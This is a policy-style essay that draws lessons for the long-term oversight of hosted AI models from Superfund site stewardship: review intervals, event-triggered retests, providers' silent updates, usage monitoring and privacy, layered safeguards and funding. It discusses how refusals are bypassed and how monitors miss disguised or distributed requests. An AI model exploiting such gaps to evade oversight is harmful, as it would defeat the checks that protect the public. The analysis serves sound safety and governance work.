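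New Hampshire Bulletin's *EPA* (2024) reports that EPA assessed the risk to a child playing there for an hour a day, 45 days a year, for six years. The index of health risks other than cancer came to 43, against a target of 1. EPA's project manager said the levels in the water hadn't really changed since testing began, but research on the chemicals had. NHPR reports that regulators also found PFAS in several layers of the landfill's cap, so the cap itself may be adding to the pollution.

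At Coakley, EPA applied the new toxicity figures within a few months, but more than 30 years had passed before anyone found the chemicals. Acting on a discovery can also be slow. At Tinkham Garage, another New Hampshire site, EPA stopped pumping out polluted groundwater in 2003 because monitoring and modelling suggested that natural processes would complete the cleanup, according to EPA's *Community Involvement Plan* (2024). Testing found PFAS there in 2018, but EPA did not announce its final decision to extend the public water supply to affected homes until October 2025.

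Vapour intrusion has reopened many more cases. It happens when solvents evaporate from polluted soil or groundwater and the vapour seeps into the buildings above. In 2011 EPA published new findings on one such solvent, trichloroethylene. Massachusetts then cut the level in household air that triggers urgent action from 85 micrograms per cubic metre to 6, because the vapour might damage a baby's heart in the first eight weeks of pregnancy. *TCE Sites Awaken* (Alexander) reports that state officials screened more than 900 closed sites and chose 179 for follow-up, including sites whose owners had met every standard of the time. *Addressing Potential TCE Exposures at Closed Sites* (Locke, 2017) reports that about a quarter of the follow-ups had led to further work by June 2017.

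A review every five years will rarely catch a danger in time if it can do its damage in eight weeks. The Massachusetts officials checked every site on their list after one new finding, without waiting for each site's scheduled review. That is probably the better approach for AI, since a new way around refusals may work on dozens of models at once.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose reviewers examine a model every *T* years, and each review has a probability *p* of catching a failure that has already happened. Failures are equally likely at any moment, so on average the next review is *T*/2 away. If every review catches the failure independently with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* reviews on average. The first comes after *T*/2, and each of the other 1/*p* − 1 adds another *T*. The expected delay is therefore

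*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Time between reviews | Average delay if a review catches 50% of failures | Average delay if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 7.5 years | 3.1 years |
| One year | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| Six months | 9 months | 3.7 months |
| Three months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |

Better reviews can help as much as more frequent ones. Raising *p* from 50 per cent to 100 per cent would cut the average delay to a third, and so would reviewing three times as often. Some delays are also much longer than the average. If quarterly reviews each catch half of the failures present, one failure in eight gets past three reviews and lasts at least nine months.

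The assumption of independence is optimistic, because reviewers who repeat the same tests will probably miss the same failure again. If their method can detect only half of all failures but always catches those, *p* averages 50 per cent at the first review, but later reviews won't find the remaining failures until somebody changes the method. This is a strong reason to bring in new testers and new attacks at each review.

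For comparison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five months after Claude Fable 5, with another version in between. A delay of 4.5 months would take up nearly all of that time. A delay of 7.5 years would be 18 times as long as the five months, and by then few people might still be using the model or anything like it. Even quarterly reviews would often produce findings about a model that most customers were about to stop using, though those findings could still be useful if the next version had the same weakness.

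### Reviews triggered by events

A regulator could instead require a review whenever something happens that might undermine the last one. For a model with suppressed capabilities, the obvious triggers are a new method of drawing them out, an incident, and a change to the model or its safeguards. The file for Heron, the imaginary model, already lists one trigger, a public method that extracts more than 10 correct answers. If somebody published the July 2027 attack in February, the company should have tested it then.

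The dispute over Fable 5 shows how fast such a trigger may have to work. The US government issued its order three days after the launch, long before a quarterly review would have begun.

Triggers work only if someone notices the event and tells the reviewers. New attacks often become public, and incidents sometimes do, but a provider can change its own model or filters without anyone outside knowing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much providers disclose about changes after release in *Silent Updates*. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions worth up to 37 points. They also looked at seven services that host other companies' models. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary customer access, recording a source for every score, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

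The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44 per cent. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Some of the individual results matter more for stewardship than the totals:

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A public list of changes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented exact version that customers can keep using | 5 |
| Terms that don't restrict outside benchmarking | 3 |
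| Notes that point out changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way to confirm that the running model is the one the company tested | 0 |

The companies usually announce new models and prices but are less consistent about announcing changes to existing models. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A reviewer who tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and end of that period would have tested different models.

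The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still handle changes carefully in private. With only one scorer, small differences between companies mean little. But the zero in the last row is hard to dismiss, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The zero is also technically avoidable. Replicate, one of the hosting services, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so testers can later confirm that they are running exactly the same files.

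Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes:

- If a change shifts a model's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider has to repeat the full evaluation.
- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far, the provider has to update its documents.
- If the provider alters a filter, the tools a model can use, its token budget or another part of the surrounding system, it has to disclose that within a fixed time.

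Abraham and Bucknall point out that companies in aviation, medicines and medical devices already work under formal rules for changes. They admit that providers could learn to do well on the fixed tests while their models changed in other ways, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. Their system also wouldn't catch a failure like Heron's in July 2027, when the provider hadn't changed anything. A regulator would need a separate trigger for new attacks, and perhaps another for a large fall in the price of running the model.

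### What monitoring sees and what it costs in privacy

The provider of a hosted model can detect problems between reviews by monitoring what customers ask and what the model answers, and by looking for accounts that keep probing the same subject. If a new attack becomes popular, the provider may notice a sudden rise in strange prompts before anyone publishes the method. Monitoring is much weaker against an attacker who makes each request look harmless or spreads the work over several companies' models. It also can't show what a customer does with an answer.

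A provider can become unable to see how its model is used even without a theft or a public release. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Hosts also use different filters and compress models differently. A steward would need reports from every host, or the right to inspect each host. When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot see any of that use.

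Many customers consider it an advantage that no data goes back to the provider, and AISI lists this kind of private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models. Monitoring chatbot use raises privacy concerns that checking the water level in a well does not, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' plans.

False alarms make monitoring more intrusive. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with a weapon (these numbers are invented). A monitor that catches 99 per cent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If staff read everything it flagged, they would read roughly 1,000 innocent people's conversations for each dangerous one. A second automatic check could reduce that number, but it would also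 miss some attempts.

Periodic review also depends on how long a provider keeps conversations. If a failure lasts 4.5 months before anyone finds it, a provider with Anthropic's 30-day default can check less than a quarter of that period to see who used it. Keeping everything for a year would solve that problem, but it would also create a large store of private conversations that thieves, courts and governments would want. A reasonable compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer and delete the rest quickly, but the monitor is likely to miss a new kind of attack. Heavy monitoring might also push some customers, including harmless ones, towards models that nobody monitors.

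### When nobody reports a trigger

Scheduled reviews are still useful because some failures produce no event that anyone will report. A criminal who finds a way around a model's refusals has good reason to keep it secret, and a provider may prefer not to examine its own product too closely. Gradual changes are also easy to miss. If the price of tokens falls by a few per cent a month, no single month's drop seems to justify a review, but after a year an attacker can do much more with the same money.

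A scheduled review takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem. In the 2024 fiscal year, EPA and other federal agencies completed 261 five-year reviews of Superfund sites. They judged 10 remedies "not protective" and deferred judgment on 42, so about one review in five ended without even a short-term assurance of safety. Officials may already have known about some of these problems, so the figures don't show how many the reviews discovered. Scheduled reviews also give regulators a routine way to ask new questions about old sites. In 2012, for instance, EPA recommended that reviewers consider vapour intrusion when judging whether a remedy protects people, according to the legal article *Vapor Intrusion*.

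The two kinds of review work best together. Suppose outsiders report 80 per cent of a model's failures after an average of two weeks, and six-monthly reviews that each catch half of failures have to find the rest. The average delay is then

0.8 × 0.5 months + 0.2 × 9 months = 2.2 months,

compared with nine months for the scheduled reviews alone. If the regulator dropped the scheduled reviews, the reported failures would still come to light in two weeks, but nobody would be looking for the remaining fifth.

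## Will anyone keep watch for decades?

A six-monthly review is useless if nobody carries it out, as is a ban on digging if the person responsible forgets to record it. American regulators have overseen contaminated sites for more than 40 years, and auditors have checked several times whether the regulators do what they promised.

### Restrictions that existed only on paper

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 268 sites for *Hazardous Waste Sites* (2005). The sites fell under Superfund or a second federal programme, which covers businesses that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. GAO staff read the decision documents, interviewed site managers and asked for the legal papers behind the restrictions. They didn't choose the sites at random, so the percentages don't apply to the whole country, but they included all 53 Superfund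 sites that EPA took off the national priority list in fiscal years 2001 to 2003.

EPA's guidance told planners to consider four things about each restriction: its aim, its legal form, its timing, and who would set it up, monitor it and enforce it. Of the 108 recent decision documents that called for restrictions, 69 didn't show that planners had considered all four. The 93 Superfund documents among them were much better on aims than on responsibility:

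| What the document stated | Documents, out of 93 |
|---|---|
| The aim of the restrictions, at least in general terms | 86 |
| Some legal form, or a list of options | 81 |
| How long the restrictions should last | 45 |
| The specific legal form of each restriction | 35 |
| When the restrictions should start | 25 |
| Who would enforce them | 13 |
| Who would monitor them | 11 |

EPA replied that planners may leave these points vague on purpose, because nobody has yet decided who will do the work. That is reasonable early on, as long as somebody remembers to decide later. At 32 of the 53 sites, enough waste remained that restrictions were probably appropriate, but only 24 of those sites had all the restrictions in place before they came off the list. At four of the others, EPA's site managers believed that restrictions existed. When GAO asked for the documents, the managers learned that nobody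 had ever set them up. An EPA official thought that managers had probably lost track during the long wait between the end of the clean-up and the site's removal from the list.

Five-year reviews are supposed to catch missing restrictions. GAO interviewed the officials in charge of 36 sites with remaining waste, and eight of them had not verified that the restrictions existed. Three generally didn't check, and one wasn't sure whether a review included that check. The other four said they did check, but the restrictions they believed were in place had never existed.

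Between reviews, people also broke restrictions that did exist. At one site, nobody was allowed to use the groundwater without EPA's written approval. During its April 2003 review, EPA discovered that somebody had pumped more than 25 million gallons for drinking water in 2002. The official in charge didn't know how long the pumping had gone on. At another site, GAO's staff found people digging when they visited. The restriction there required someone to monitor the workers' safety precautions, but EPA's site manager didn't know about the digging and hadn't visited for four years.

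Other parties did little to fill the gap. Polluters, owners or local authorities had their own monitoring duties at 26 of the 32 sites. At fewer than half of these sites, the duties included checking that people obeyed the restrictions. They never included checking that the restrictions existed. One town official refused to monitor a site despite strong evidence of trespassing.

The safety of one site depended on a neighbouring plant, whose wells pumped about 10 million gallons a day and captured contaminants from an old landfill before they could spread. If the plant closed, the pumping would stop. EPA had not called for any restrictions there, and asked the state to monitor whether the wells kept running. The filters around a hosted AI model similarly depend on a business continuing to operate.

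### Twenty years later

Until shortly before GAO's audit, EPA had no system that showed which sites had restrictions. It was just starting a tracking database, and GAO warned that the entries described the restrictions planners had intended rather than those in place. GAO closed its recommendation about the database in 2009, on the understanding that EPA would keep checking the data.

EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Institutional Control Documentation in the Superfund Enterprise Management System* (2025) examined 70 sites that were due to receive about $1.4 billion for new construction. Of the 29 sites with restrictions in place, 15 had no data in the part of EPA's database meant for restrictions. Of the 52 sites with planned restrictions, 41 had no data there. Because of these gaps, headquarters can't use the database to find out which sites have a problem. A blank entry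 doesn't prove that a restriction is missing, because the legal papers may be elsewhere in the system, and this wasn't a random sample either.

The causes are mundane. EPA's manuals required these data for planning and reporting only from 2010 to 2012, and the manuals from 2015 onwards no longer discussed the requirement. EPA then spent $26.5 million upgrading the database, but the new version can't track restrictions that are planned but not yet in place, as the version from the 2000s could. GAO had found that managers forgot restrictions they still had to set up, and this feature would help with that. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended adding it, but EPA disagreed.

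The public record has gaps too. EPA had told Congress that anyone could find every five-year review with its online search tool. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Accessing Superfund Five-Year Reviews Listed in the EPA's Annual Reports to Congress* (2025) found that, of the reviews listed for 2021 to 2023, the tool was missing 56 per cent of those for federal sites and about 15 per cent of the rest, though some were on other EPA pages. Six months later, EPA's *Fiscal Year 2024 Report to Congress Superfund Five-Year Reviews* (2025) again said that every review was accessible. EPA may have filled the gaps by then.

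Even a restriction with complete paperwork can fail if nobody enforces it. At the Escambia Wood site in Pensacola, Florida, covenants forbid living on the land. In June 2024 the inspector general reported that nobody had enforced them, that many homeless people were camping there, and that fences and signs were in poor condition or missing. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2022 Report to Congress Superfund Five-Year Reviews* (2023) lists a September 2022 review of the site with the verdict "short-term protective". The camp may have appeared after that review, but the next one wasn't due until 2027.

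### What the reviews conclude

EPA's *Fiscal Year 2020 Report to Congress Superfund Five-Year Reviews* (2021) and EPA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report to Congress Superfund Five-Year Reviews* give verdicts for two more years:

| Verdict | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 95 | 84 | 64 | 54 |
| Short-term protective | 134 | 128 | 143 | 140 |
| Will be protective | 21 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
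| Deferred | 34 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Not protective | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| All reviews | 293 | 263 | 256 | 261 |

The share of sites with the best verdict fell from 32 per cent in 2020 to 21 per cent in 2024. EPA doesn't explain the fall. It may not mean that sites got worse, because most are reviewed only once every five years, so each year's figure mostly covers different sites. A site with several parts also gets the verdict of its worst part.

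Late, unfinished or missing military reports account for half of the increase in deferred verdicts since 2022. At federal facilities, the agency that owns the land writes the review and EPA decides whether to accept it. In 2024, these facilities accounted for only 40 of the 261 reviews but 20 of the 42 deferrals. At 15 of those 20, all military, the report reached EPA late, unfinished or not at all, so EPA had to meet the legal deadline without a proper report. That was up from four such cases in 2022 and five in 2023. Some of the other deferrals reflect real uncertainty, for instance about forever chemicals in the groundwater or vapour in nearby homes.

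Reviews at other sites are almost always on time. EPA completed 218 of the 219 that fell due in 2024 and all 231 that fell due in 2022. But the lists behind these figures may be incomplete. The 2024 report includes a review of the Lake Calumet Cluster in Illinois with a due date of 2012, yet the 2022 and 2023 reports don't list it as overdue. Either the date is a misprint or the site was left out of the count for years.

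### Planning for failure

In 2000 the National Research Council headed one of its findings on the Department of Energy's waste sites "Institutional Controls Will Fail". It expected failures "possibly in the near term", with harm to people and the environment. Two years earlier, the law professors John Applegate and Stephen Dycus had raised a similar doubt about the nuclear weapons complex in an article called *Institutional Controls or Emperor's New Clothes?*

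The council still suggested that stewardship might be an alternative to clean-up for tens of years or even a few hundred, though perhaps not for hazards that last thousands. It also wanted planners to study how institutions fail as carefully as they study how barriers fail. The designers of a repository for high-level nuclear waste have to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Nobody applied a comparable test to the office meant to guard a site. If planners examine institutions less strictly than barriers, a plan that relies on institutions will look safer than it is. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested its filters against thousands of attacks but assumed that its staff would maintain them for ten years.

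The council set out nine principles for designing stewardship so that failures do less damage. The last column lists ways a regulator might apply them to a hosted model.

| Principle | At a waste site | For a hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Several barriers, and several organisations watching them | Refusal training and filters, with outside testers as well as the provider's own |
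| Complementarity and consistency | A cap that still allows monitoring, and bonuses that don't reward hasty land transfers | Pay for safety staff that doesn't depend on launch dates |
| Foresight | Monitoring equipment built into the cap from the start | Logs and access for testers ready before release |
| Accountability | People who must answer for failures and correct them | A named steward with the power to restrict the model |
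| Transparency | A public decision with public reasons | A published summary of the remaining capabilities and why the regulator accepted them |
| Feasibility | No reliance on untested technology or guaranteed funding | No reliance on an unlearning method that only its inventors have tested |
| Stability | Parts that need little upkeep | Retired weights on a disk with no network connection |
| Iteration | Regular reconsideration of whether the site could be made safer | Scheduled retests, and new attempts to remove the capability |
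| Follow-through and flexibility | Action on new findings, and no needless loss of future options | Prompt repairs, and no copies that the provider can't recall |

The first principle has two parts. The council uses "layering" for several measures with the same purpose and "redundancy" for several organisations with the same task. The difference matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a model has three safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year (these figures are invented). If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that one company runs all three, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that it stops maintaining them because of a budget cut or bankruptcy. The chance of losing all three becomes

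0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 per cent.

Adding a fourth safeguard would barely change this 5.1 per cent chance of failure. Adding a second organisation with its own safeguards and the same chance of failure would reduce it to about 0.051<sup>2</sup>, or 0.26 per cent, as long as no single event could disable both. Refusal training, filters and account checks are layers, but one company usually runs them all. The council warns that redundancy leads to chaos without careful coordination and trust.

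Extra safeguards can also create new weaknesses. At Decatur, Illinois, the agricultural company ADM injects carbon dioxide deep underground. In 2024 it emerged that a well used to monitor the storage had corroded and that fluid had escaped through it from the rock layer meant to hold it. EPA issued an order in 2025, and injection has since restarted. Monitoring an AI model carries a similar risk. Outside evaluators need access to a version with few safeguards, and a thief could use any account or copy that provides this access.

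### In defence of the stewards

The audits measure failures of procedure more than harm to people. A missing covenant exposes nobody unless somebody digs or drills, and a cap may work without an entry in a database. Decision documents are also public, so auditors can compare the site with them. Auditors would have found far fewer failures in a programme that kept no records.

The reviews do find real faults. A five-year review caught the 25 million gallons of pumping, though at least a year late. In 2024 EPA rejected the Navy's own conclusions at four naval sites because of forever chemicals, and it rated one of them, Ault Field on Whidbey Island in Washington State, "not protective". If the Navy had been the only judge of its own sites, its conclusions would have stood. This is good evidence for having an outside body decide the verdict on an AI model, even when the provider does most of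 the testing.

Restrictions also became more common over time. Among the sites GAO studied that came off the Superfund list with waste remaining, 2 of 4 had restrictions in the early 1990s, compared with 28 of 32 in the early 2000s. Many sites had more than one restriction, so losing a deed notice didn't always leave a site unprotected.

Another strength of the system is that independent auditors check EPA's work. EPA's reviewers failed to notice that some restrictions had never existed, and GAO found this out by asking for the documents. Twenty years later, the inspector general found that the tracking was still poor. It is discouraging that the problem lasted so long, but without these auditors probably nobody outside EPA would have known about it. A regulator of AI models would need auditors with the same right to ask for proof.

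### Money that comes and goes

Stewardship needs money every year, including years in which nothing goes wrong. GAO reports that annual appropriations for Superfund fell from about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 to about $537 million in fiscal 2024. That drop overstates how much the programme has lost, because special taxes also help to pay for it and raised $1.44 billion in fiscal 2023. But Congress let those taxes expire at the end of 1995 and began to restore them only in 2021, even though the waste was still there.

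The National Research Council warned planners not to assume that the Department of Energy would always receive generous funding for oversight. An AI regulator that depended on an annual budget, or on a fee that lawmakers could abolish, could also lose its funding. Money set aside before a model's release would be safer, because later lawmakers and managers would find it harder to divert.

### AI companies as stewards

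Few AI developers are old enough to have a record of long-term stewardship. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Their products change every few months, whereas a landfill cap may stay much the same for decades. The imaginary company behind Heron neglected the old model's filter after its staff moved to the new model, much as EPA's site managers lost track of covenants after the clean-up crews left.

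Ownership can change too, and a buyer's staff might know little about the model's weaknesses. GAO found that some managers had inherited sites from the people who wrote the decision documents and might not fully understand what kind of restriction those people intended. An AI company could lose such knowledge much faster, because a whole safety team can leave within a few months.

A landfill owner may save money by neglecting the cap, but doing so doesn't attract customers. Making a model refuse less can attract them, often for good reason, since many refusals are false alarms. Each small relaxation of the safeguards may be sensible, but together they can make the barrier much weaker. A regulator therefore needs to compare the current safeguards with those in the original approval, not only with last month's.

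The European and New York offices that oversee AI developers are also young and very small. Youth doesn't rule out success, since EPA was only ten years old when Congress passed the Superfund law. But after four decades, EPA still struggles to keep track of restrictions. It would be optimistic to expect a new AI office to do better in its first few years with far fewer people.

The limited evidence about AI companies points the same way. In the study of AI incidents by Mumtaz and co-authors, outsiders rather than the companies discovered nearly all the problems. The study left out malicious misuse, so it can't show how well companies guard suppressed capabilities, but it gives a regulator no reason to take the companies' monitoring on trust.

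Some of the failures at waste sites would be easier to prevent for a hosted model. Somebody has to search the land records to find out whether a covenant exists, but a tester can check whether a filter is running by sending it a standard set of forbidden questions every hour, at almost no cost. This check would quickly reveal a safeguard that someone had switched off or never installed, though it wouldn't detect a new attack. The regulator should run the check from an ordinary customer account so that the provider can't give the tester a better-protected version.

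A hosted model may also need care for much less time than a landfill. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the steward stops doing its job (again an invented figure). The chance of at least one lapse in 30 years is

1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 45 per cent,

but over the six years between Heron's release and the deletion of its last copy it is only about 11 per cent. Deleting old models promptly may therefore do more for safety than trying to build an institution that never fails. Anthropic's promise to keep its old weights pulls the other way, because it creates a duty of care that could last for decades.

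A regulator also needs to decide in advance what happens when a provider doesn't cooperate. When the Army or the Air Force sent no report, EPA usually deferred its verdict and the base carried on as before, so the late party faced few consequences. For a hosted model, the regulator could automatically require a provider that missed the deadline to restrict the riskiest uses until the review was complete. The provider would then lose money by delaying, and the safeguard would no longer depend on an official remembering to chase the report.
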